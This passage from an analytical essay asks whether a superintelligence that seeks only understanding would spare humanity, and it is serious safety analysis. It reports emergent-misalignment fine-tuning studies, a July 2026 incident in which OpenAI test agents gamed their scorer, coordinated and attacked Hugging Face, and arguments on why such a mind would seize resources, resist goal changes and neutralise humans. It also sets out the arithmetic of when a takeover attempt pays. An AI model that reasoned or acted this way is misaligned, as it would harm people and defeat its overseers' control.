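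The essay describes one way this convergence might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. A superintelligence that tried to understand the universe fully might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why the universe exists, and might give up its old desires to serve that purpose. A contemplative intellect would be especially likely to look for one. But we have no reason to assume that the purpose would have anything to do with humans. Even a superintelligence designed to be friendly might conclude that we don't matter and, with some regret, set us aside.

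A reader of the essay objected that Kant never held that reason directs everyone towards a particular end. Kant thought that reason imposes a formal principle on anyone who acts, and that this principle requires us to treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means. If he was right, a superintelligence that followed reason would have to respect us. The moral truth could therefore favour humans, but whether it does depends on which moral theory is correct, and we haven't settled that.

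Häggström discusses hedonistic utilitarianism, a theory that would be much worse for us. It holds that we ought to maximise total pleasure minus total suffering. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that a mind acting on this theory would have strong reasons to turn matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the mind would replace us.

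Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are turned into hedonium. This would reduce the universe's possible pleasure by only about a hundred-billionth. But a mind that always did what was morally best by this theory would not accept even that loss. People could get the compromise only by building a mind whose moral motives did not always override its other motives, and the safety argument requires that they always do.

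Some defenders of convergence accept this and say we shouldn't object if it would be best for something better to replace us. They may be right about what we ought to want, but they have given up the claim that we would be safe.

### Spinoza on wanting others to understand

There is an argument that avoids most of these difficulties because it starts from the love of understanding itself. The seventeenth-century philosopher Benedict de Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* in the style of Euclid, with numbered propositions and proofs. In Propositions 36 and 37 of Part IV, he argues that people who seek understanding for themselves will want it for others too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

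- People guided by reason seek understanding above everything else.
- Everyone can enjoy this good equally, because one person's understanding takes nothing away from another's.
- Nothing is more useful to a human being than other humans who live by reason.
- So people guided by reason want others to live by reason as well, and therefore to understand.

Spinoza adds that we love a thing more steadily when we see that other people love it. He also claims that the desire to share grows with a person's knowledge of God. Spinoza uses "God" to mean something close to nature as a whole. On this view, the mind that understood the most would also have the strongest desire to teach others.

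A contemplative intellect already has the goal this argument starts from, so nobody would need to add a moral one. Spinoza is also right that sharing a theorem doesn't use it up. If a superintelligence taught us a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, it would understand the proof as well as before. But the argument depends on other people being useful, and a number theorist who is very useful to her colleagues would be much less useful to a mind that could do her life's work in a second.

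In a note to Proposition 37, Spinoza turns to animals, which are not useful to us in this way, and dismisses the law against slaughtering them as the product of superstition and soft-hearted pity. He doesn't deny that animals feel, but he thinks their nature and emotions differ from ours and that we may therefore use them as we please. He adds that a creature's right extends as far as its power, so we have far more right over animals than they have over us.

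If a superintelligence drew this line by power, humans would be on the same side as animals. If it went by shared emotions, we would probably still be there, since a horse's fear is presumably more like ours than anything in a machine would be. If it went by usefulness, we might count as colleagues, but only for a while.

Our best hope is that we share reason with a superintelligence. Spinoza thinks that people agree in nature insofar as they are guided by reason, and we can follow a proof, which no horse can. If being able to follow any proof is enough, then a superintelligence would belong with us and would want us to understand. But reason comes in degrees. Spinoza, who was not a cruel man, drew the line just below his own species, and a superintelligence might draw it higher, counting only minds that could hold all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in view at once.

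Most people today would reject Spinoza's view of animals, because they think an animal's pain matters even if the animal is useless to us. If a superintelligence agreed with them, that might protect us. But its reason would then be compassion or a moral principle, neither of which would have come from Spinoza's argument about understanding.

### The conduct of ethics professors

If understanding morality makes people behave better, we might expect professional ethicists to show some sign of it. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could compare the answers with what the professors had actually done.

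The ethicists held stricter views on some of the eight matters, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them. The contrast between views and behaviour was sharpest for meat. About 60 per cent of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammal meat regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel (2009) found that specialist ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books.

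Moral arguments sometimes change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity, then checked receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

This is weak evidence about a superintelligence. An ethicist may understand morality only slightly better than a chemist does, and a much larger gap in understanding might have a much larger effect. A machine also might not be weak-willed, as humans are. But the students who gave up their burgers presumably already cared about animals a little, and a mind that wanted only proofs would have no such concern for an argument to appeal to.

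### When narrow training changes a whole character

In language models, some good and bad traits seem to occur together. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first released in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks to write code with security flaws, which it then did more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

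Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. One popular theory is that a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and that fine-tuning shifts it towards one of them. Someone who puts security holes in a stranger's program without warning probably behaves badly in other ways too.

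The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the figure of 20 per cent came from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6 per cent. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve openly available models showed it in both training runs, and those two were among the largest. In five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping the training early, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task.

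*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise finds that the effect depends on seemingly minor features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can misbehave in quite different ways. So a model that gets worse in one respect won't necessarily get worse in all others.

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other things. None of these answers was harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on average. Training it on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. The model may have learned from human writing that people who boast of odd tastes also like to break other norms, so the result doesn't show that bad taste itself makes a mind immoral. Still, training a model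 to love beauty might change its conduct in ways that depend on whose idea of beauty the laboratory uses.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted the answers by how wrong they were. When the training answers were about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent with mildly wrong training answers to more than 60 per cent with the most absurd ones. After training, the model gave wrong answers to open questions but still tended to favour the true answer in a multiple-choice test.

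Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspected that the misalignment came from asserting things the model did not believe. To test this, they took twelve recent news events and trained the model on a false version of each in two ways. One set of examples came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which it was true, which made the model more likely to believe it. For eleven of the twelve events, the coherent story caused less misalignment. So in these models, something like lying seems to do more damage than being mistaken. Models that learned the true versions behaved about as well as before, so the experiment doesn't show that training on truths makes a model kinder.

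The best evidence for an improvement comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers devoted 5 per cent of a model's training to conversations that rewarded fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. A model that had practised good conduct only in conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

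The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations, because Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The model with the good traits refused more requests on the alignment tests (23.9 per cent against 13.2 per cent), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they compared only the questions both models had answered.

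These results give some support to the hope that a model trained to be truthful would be good in other ways too. But Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded truthfulness together with concern for people, so we can't tell what rewarding truthfulness alone would have done. They also compared many OpenAI models and found that a model's score on one alignment test only weakly predicted its score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.1.

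A love of truth is a desire to find things out, which is also different from being truthful with other people. A physiologist can report every result honestly and still be cruel to the dogs she experiments on.

Good traits may occur together in language models because they occur together in the people whose writing the models learned from. If so, a mind trained differently might have some of them without the others. Schmidhuber's agent, which opens red boxes to look for new geometric patterns, could become intensely curious without ever encountering a kind person to imitate.

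## Whether a goal of pure thought leads to taking resources

A superintelligence whose only goal is to prove a theorem may still need a great deal of equipment. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. Those computers would take metal, land and electricity that people use for other things, even if the program disliked no one.

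Yudkowsky discussed a version of the story in section 5.2.6 of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credited it to Minsky in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, credits Minsky more tentatively. In its version, someone asks an AI for a proof, and the AI kills humanity in the process of turning all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute.

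An AI that wanted to help the mathematician who asked for the proof would see that he can't use it once he is dead. The story works only if the AI wants the proof for its own sake or follows the request to the letter. A contemplative intellect fits the first case, because it wants understanding for its own sake.

Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the solar system's resources. Their proof shows that a hard theorem may need far fewer resources than Minsky's story suggests. It doesn't refute his argument, because nobody has shown that Claude wanted the proof for its own sake.

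### From a theorem to a power supply

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which rejects the idea that an AI with harmless goals will be harmless. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill out a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

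Suppose a superintelligence's only final goal is to understand a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. It doesn't know how hard the proof will be. Faster hardware and better algorithms would let it try more ideas, so it has a reason to want both, and to study and improve its own workings. Hardware needs energy and materials, so it has a reason to want those too.

The search may also take years, so the machine, like the AI that calculates pi, has a reason to stay on. Perhaps it also has a reason to keep copies of itself in distant places, so that one flood can't destroy them all. It also has Gandhi's reason for refusing to let anyone change its goal. Bostrom thinks keeping a goal is in a sense more basic than survival for software, because software can copy itself and move between bodies.

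Humans can unplug the machine, rewrite it and use its electricity to heat their homes. So the machine has a reason to keep them from interfering, even though its goal isn't about humans. Bostrom writes in a note that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

Each of these reasons can fail. An agent with good expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception to self-preservation, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may destroy itself and leave the stronger to pursue it. A mind that wanted Goldbach's conjecture proved by anybody might do this, but one whose goal was to understand the proof would have to survive.

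A machine could also have a reason to want electricity without having sufficient reason to steal it. If it depended on an electricity company, it would probably pay its bills. But it would behave well only as long as that served its goal, which was the weakness in Kraut's argument that Aristotle's philosopher does better by being just. Bostrom makes the same point about the AI that calculates pi, which would stop cooperating as soon as it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

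### The energy cost of thinking

As Spinoza assumed, sharing a theorem doesn't use it up. But finding it and thinking about it use energy, because thinking takes place in a physical system.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum cost. To erase a bit, a computer takes a memory cell that could hold 0 or 1 and forces it to hold 0. Two possible states become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the computer to make up for this by releasing heat. If *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, the minimum energy is

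E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing a computer's power supply in watts by this number gives the most bits it could erase each second.

The table also shows what this would mean for a mind that looked for a proof by brute force, trying every string of bits of a given length. It assumes that each try erases only one bit, though a real search would erase far more.

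| Power supply | Bits erased per second | Longest strings it could try exhaustively in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain, 20 watts | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 97 bits |
| A large power station, 1 gigawatt | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 123 bits |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth, 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts | 6.1 × 10³⁷ | 150 bits |
| The whole output of the Sun, 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 181 bits |

The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but capturing all of it would let the searcher try strings only 31 bits longer than Earth's sunlight would allow. That is about four characters of text, and the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. For a single hard theorem, a good idea may therefore help more than the energy of a whole star. This counts against Minsky's story, at least for a mind that expects to have good ideas.

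This matters much less if the mind wants to go on thinking. The amount a mind can think grows roughly in proportion to its energy, so 2.2 billion times the power could mean 2.2 billion times as many thoughts. A mind that wanted as many deep theorems as possible might find each one harder than the last, but it could still use the extra energy.

Landauer's minimum energy applies to erasing bits, not to every step of a computation. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by making every step reversible. Such a computer would need extra memory or extra time, and correcting its errors would still use energy. The minimum is also proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvins it is a hundredth of what it is in a warm room.

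Today's chips are nowhere near the limit. They use roughly a trillionth of a joule for one low-precision multiplication, several hundred million times the minimum for one bit, though a multiplication involves many bits. A superintelligence that designed better chips could do far more thinking with the same electricity. But that wouldn't necessarily make it want less electricity. Bostrom points out that the value of resources depends on what technology can do with them, and better chips would get more thought out of every watt.

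### A single proof and a little more certainty

An AI that wants only one proof might still have a use for more resources after finding it. Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips suggests why. After making them, the AI could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications.

The same thing can happen with a theorem. Suppose a mind has what looks like a proof of Goldbach's conjecture and is 99 per cent sure that it is correct. It can run a check that finds and repairs nine out of ten of the errors that might remain. After *n* such checks, the chance that the proof is still wrong is

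0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

The first check raises the mind's chance of having a correct proof from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the second raises it to 99.99. The tenth adds only about nine chances in a trillion. But if the mind wants only to maximise that chance, and the check uses up nothing it cares about, it will run the tenth check and then the eleventh.

The mind could keep checking a formal proof even after a computer had verified every step. It could doubt the computer and build another from different parts. It could also doubt the axioms, because a proof from contradictory axioms is worthless, and search for a contradiction by deriving one consequence after another. If the axioms are consistent, that search never ends. The two groups that certified the Riemann proof needed only a day, but they presumably had other things to do, and a mind with one final goal would not have that reason to stop.

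A very small risk would be enough to stop the mind from checking its proof again. Suppose each check carries a one-in-a-million risk that angry humans will destroy the mind and its proof. The fourth check raises the chance that the proof is right by about nine in a million, so it is worth the risk. The fifth raises it by only about nine in ten million, which is less than the risk, so the mind stops after four.

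A mind bent on certainty would have reason to reduce any risk that humans would someday destroy its work. If that risk were one in a thousand, making humans unable to destroy the work would raise the mind's chance of success more than a second or later check of the work would. Whether it tried would depend on how risky the attempt was.

The argument also applies to a mind that wants only to be left alone with its thoughts. Bostrom rejects as "entirely unwarranted" the suggestion that a superintelligence without rivals would take just enough computing power to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world. Even if it cared only about what happened in one small region of space, it could use resources from elsewhere to build backups and defences, or computers to plan the best use of the region. Getting those resources might also take little effort. If it could build one spacecraft that made copies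 of itself from the materials it found, a single launch could eventually give it access to a large part of the observable universe.

### Changing the goal

Designers might therefore try to prevent a system designed to find proofs from taking resources to do so, perhaps with a threshold, a time limit or a penalty for side effects.

With a threshold, the mind might want a plan that gives it at least a 99.9 per cent chance of having a correct proof, and place no value on a higher chance. In the Goldbach example, it would run one check and stop. But the threshold doesn't restrict how the mind reaches it. If renting a computer and stealing one both lead to 99.9 per cent, the mind has no reason to prefer renting. And if the theorem is so hard that no plan reaches the threshold, the designers still have to decide what the mind should do. If they design it to get as close as possible, it is a maximiser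 again in those cases.

The wording of the goal also matters. If the designers tell the mind to maximise the probability that it has reached 99.9 per cent, it can doubt whether it has, perhaps because its memory is faulty. It then goes back to checking endlessly, this time to confirm that it reached 99.9 per cent.

The goal could have a time limit, so that it counts only what the mind understands by midnight on Friday. The mind would then have no reason to send a spacecraft to the nearest star, which is more than four light years away, or to make sure that it survives the weekend. But it would still have a reason to seize computers on Monday, and it would have no reason to care what state the world is in on Saturday. If fast computing poisoned a river, and this affected the mathematics only after Friday, the mind would have no reason to avoid it.

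Making the mind impatient would restrain it less than giving it a deadline. Suppose it counts anything that happens next year half as much as the same thing this year. Bostrom points out that such an agent discounts future costs as well as future benefits. If an expedition next year would be worth launching without the discount, it is still worth launching when its costs and benefits are both halved.

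A penalty on side effects lowers the mind's score for every change it causes apart from the proof. This can work as the angry humans did in the example, except that the mind can't remove the penalty by overpowering anyone. LessWrong Wiki likewise notes that an AI with the goal of using as few resources as possible would limit its own growth.

Penalizing a mind for side effects is difficult because designers must define what counts as one. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would affect the careers of several number theorists, so a mind with a strict penalty might keep the proof secret. If the penalty counted only the electricity the mind used, the mind might persuade people to run the calculations for it. If the penalty counted every change in the world from one day to the next, whoever caused it, the mind would have a reason to stop people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare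 the world with how it would have been without the mind, but someone would have to work out how it would have been.

These measures would probably work better together. A system that only had to be 99.9 per cent sure of its answer by a set date, and was penalised for the energy it used, would have much less reason to take over the Earth than Minsky's program. But a love of mathematics does not come with any of these limits. Hardy's desire to understand number theory, for example, had no deadline.

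### How far power-seeking follows

Philosophers have also questioned whether instrumental convergence holds as widely as Bostrom and Omohundro suggest. Gallow (2024) accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. He warns that the claim can become trivial, because everyone has a reason to want power if it means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up. Thorstad (2024) examines several theorems about power-seeking from research on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them. He argues that the theorems don't show what people have claimed and don't strongly support fears of a catastrophe.

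Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says that both critiques mainly point out a lack of support for the claim and don't try to refute it. He agrees that the theorems rest on substantial assumptions. One theorem, for example, assumes that the world is divided into regions and that the agent allocates resources among them by particular rules. He therefore looks for a more general argument.

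Tarsney measures an agent's power by what it can bring about. In any position, an agent can choose among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he imagines drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome and excluding only complete indifference. The agent then picks the lottery it expects to serve those goals best.

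Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A, because whatever it would pick in B is also available in A, and under some goals one of the extra lotteries is better. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get much the same one by doing nothing. If A extends B's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose A and would take at least a small risk to get there.

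Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could always predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. In the four-outcome case, an agent in position A can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

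An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It can expect 1 in position A and only 5/6 in B, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It can expect 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B, so it chooses B. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how easily the agent is pleased.

A superintelligence devoted to thought might be content with almost any future in which its computer kept running, and it would mainly want protection from the few in which it didn't. One that wanted to prove as many deep theorems as possible would be content with very few futures, and it would want to steer the world towards them. The first could still endanger humans, though it seems safer, because they are an obvious source of the interruptions it wants to prevent.

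Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power tempting unless they could already expect to do very well without it, or the drawbacks of pursuing it were very large. He expects the argument to be relatively uninformative about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power.

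Some numbers show how much this depends on the mind's prospects. Suppose that taking control of the world would give a mind a 99.9 per cent chance of getting what it wants, and that a failed attempt would leave it with no chance at all. If *s* is its chance when it leaves humans in charge and *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, it should try when

q × 0.999 > s

If *s* is 30 per cent, the mind should try whenever its chance of success is a little better than 30 per cent. If *s* is 90 per cent, it needs a chance of just over 90 per cent. If *s* is 99.95 per cent, it should never try. A mind that already has nearly everything it wants is therefore much safer than an ambitious one, unless it can be almost sure of winning, as a superintelligence without serious rivals might be.

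Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power must take it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, then each has absolute power over the toppings, in his sense. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, they have to compete. Even if humans and a superintelligence devoted to mathematics agreed about the theorems, they could still want the same electricity.

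The dispute about random goals matters most when nobody knows an AI's goals. We know what a contemplative intellect wants because we have defined it that way, so we can predict what it will do without a theorem about most goals. Even if Gallow and Thorstad are right about most goals, a mind that wanted as much mathematics as possible would still have a use for the Sun. A thinker satisfied with what it had would not become dangerous because someone proved that most agents seek power. Tarsney also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, which could keep it from taking over even when that would serve its other goals.

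### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports by outside investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three of these investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, tried to find out what goals the agents were pursuing (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

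Each agent had a very limited goal, to pass one test. But many of the tests were impossible by mistake. Within hours, some agents had worked out answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had found the answers, so they spent days trying to learn how it worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Like the mind with a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the agents had what they needed and kept going because of a doubt, although their doubt was much larger than the few trillionths that mind had left.

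Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but did not have time to check the classifications in detail. An agent could have several motives. By this classification, 97 agents wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 44 were exploring in case they found something useful.

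These last two motives are the best evidence for instrumental convergence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Dwarkesh in the interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents did many things for "instrumental convergence-type reasons". For instance, they worked hard to get better internet access without a specific account of how it would help them cheat. Some reasoned that general capabilities might be useful to the group.

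Training may explain part of this. Cotra told Dwarkesh that, according to OpenAI, earlier training had rewarded some attempts to break out of test environments and taught agents to work together. An agent with such habits might collect passwords without calculating that they would be useful. But the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training, and they had detailed theories about the scorer and backup plans in case the theories were wrong. Cotra thinks habit and planning both played a part, as they do in humans.

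One agent refused a risky experiment because it put the possible benefit below 5 per cent and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent. It seems to have valued its survival as a means rather than for its own sake. Some agents, however, risked failing their own test so that others could learn from the result. Their behaviour is harder to explain in the same way, because they often expected no benefit for their own tasks. Simple instrumental convergence doesn't predict that they would help each other.

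None of these agents was a superintelligence or was devoted to thought for its own sake. They studied the scorer closely in order to get around it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that gave intellectual value as a reason for making a tool, though it also thought the tool might help another agent. The incident is evidence that a limited goal can lead capable agents to take things that belong to other people, but we can learn very little from it about a love of mathematics.

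Cotra told Dwarkesh that the impossibility of the tasks in OpenAI's tests seemed to matter more than their subject. In another of the tests, an agent with a biology task lacked a tool it needed, and it also broke out and cheated. A mind that wanted a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be in a similar position if no proof existed, except that its task might never end.

The agents thought very little about humans. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons. In about 1,300 records of the agents' work, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Cotra considered this lack of interest in humans one of the more comforting features of the incident, since the agents had made little effort to deceive their overseers. But the agents had also attacked Hugging Face without being interested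 in the people there.

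## Whether it would leave humans alone

Hugging Face had something that the agents wanted. Humans would be safer if a superintelligence wanted nothing they had, or could get all of it more easily somewhere else. According to the argument from indifference, a mind devoted to thought would be in that position:

- A contemplative intellect wants nothing for its own sake that concerns humans, so it has no wish to harm them.
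- Nearly all the matter and energy it could use lies beyond Earth.
- So it will do its thinking elsewhere and leave Earth alone.

The first premise follows from the definition of a contemplative intellect, and the second is plainly true. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in our galaxy. But the premises only give the mind a reason to work elsewhere as well as on Earth. Unlike a family that emigrates from Norway to Canada, a mind that runs as software can send a copy of itself to another star and keep every computer it has on Earth.

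A superintelligence that looked beyond Earth for matter to build computers would probably start with the Sun, which keeps us alive. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, most of which is contained in its matter, so more matter allows faster computation. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us, and the next star is 4.25 light years away.

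### Frogs, politicians and ants

Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity has no term for human welfare, but he still expects AIs to leave us mostly alone. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they can work with or compete against them. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He expects superintelligent AIs to be interested in one another, and about as interested in humans as we are in ants. He said that being smarter than ants doesn't make us kill them, and that they still far outnumber us.

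TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which he made the argument from space. He said AIs will realise that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere", since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects them to start spreading this century, travelling by radio at the speed of light, and to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

The ant comparison offers some reassurance that humanity would survive, but much less that any particular person would. People who build a house destroy the ants' nests on the site, as the farmer destroys the larks'. Ants as a group survive this because they are tiny, breed quickly and live almost everywhere, so no single building project affects more than a few of them. A project that dimmed the Sun would affect every human. Ants also have no say in where people build. If we were in their position, we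 would have lost control over our future even if most of us survived.

Several years before the speech, Schmidhuber was less reassuring. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he put the chance that badly made AI would wipe us out at "Low for the next few months." He expected people to give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with ours, and thought that physical laws and the supply of resources would determine which goals helped AIs multiply and dominate. In that competition, an AI content with one small computer would have little influence on the future. The AIs that took the most resources would have more influence, and even if they fought mainly with one another, they might do so on Earth.

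### The price of our sunlight

Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, just inside Earth's orbit. How much would it cost to leave us our light? Earth has a radius *R* of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and is *d* = 1.50 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun, so the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on it is

πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The gap in the collectors would have to move with Earth. If that was too much trouble, the mind could leave a permanent slit all the way round the orbit, which would cost about 4 parts in 100,000.

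As the story of the birds and their stones suggests, a mind that would lose little by sparing humans still needs a reason to spare them. Yudkowsky applies this to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). He compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77.18. That is the same fraction of Arnault's fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford this, but he is unlikely to pay it on a whim. If he spent $77 at a time on random things, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and far more than 2.2 billion things cost $77.

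The price also depends on the mind's goal. Let the value that it gets from the Sun's whole output be 1. For a maximiser whose value rises in proportion to its computing, and whose computing rises in proportion to its energy, sparing Earth costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Now take a mind that gets a value of 1 − (1/2)^*r* from *r* units, and let one unit be a hundredth of the Sun's output. With the whole Sun, *r* is 100 and the goal is almost completely satisfied. Giving up Earth's light then costs

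(1/2)^(100 × (1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰)) − (1/2)^100 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸

The nearly satisfied mind would spare us if it valued our survival even slightly more than this. The maximiser would have to value our survival more than 10²⁸ times as much, though that is still less than a billionth of the value it gets from the Sun. But if either mind placed no value on our survival, it would lose more by sparing us than it gained.

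Yudkowsky adds that if designers could make a superintelligence care about us, they wouldn't have to rely on the solar system being large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

A mind that needed only a kilowatt would never build the collectors, but its makers might go on to build another AI. In the same MIRI article, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. In his story, the company would call this a failure and build another. He also warns that the easiest way for a lazy AI to get what it wants might be to build an AI that isn't lazy.

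### While Earth is all it has

These figures apply to a late stage, when the mind already controls a star. At first it would have only a building full of computers and a connection to the electricity grid.

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. If the mind starts with 1 gigawatt and doubles its power every year, it will have as much as the world now generates after about 12 years, as much as all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 27, and the Sun's whole output after about 58. Earth could supply all the power it uses for nearly half of those 58 years.

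Seizing the world's power stations at the start would save the superintelligence about 12 years. It could go on thinking for as long as the Sun shines, perhaps another 5 billion years. Twelve years is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ of that time, which is more than five times the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. A maximiser that valued every year equally would therefore have a stronger reason to take our power stations early than to take our sunlight later.

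The mind that would be nearly satisfied with the whole Sun is no safer than a maximiser at this stage. With only a gigawatt, it has achieved almost none of its goal, so it has just as much reason to want more energy. It would be content this early only if a few computers could satisfy its goal.

Living things are also fuel. Nate Soares recalls calculating years ago that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. This seems about right for land. Burning every living thing on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, as much as the world's power stations now supply in nearly two centuries. The Sun emits that much in about 50 millionths of a second.

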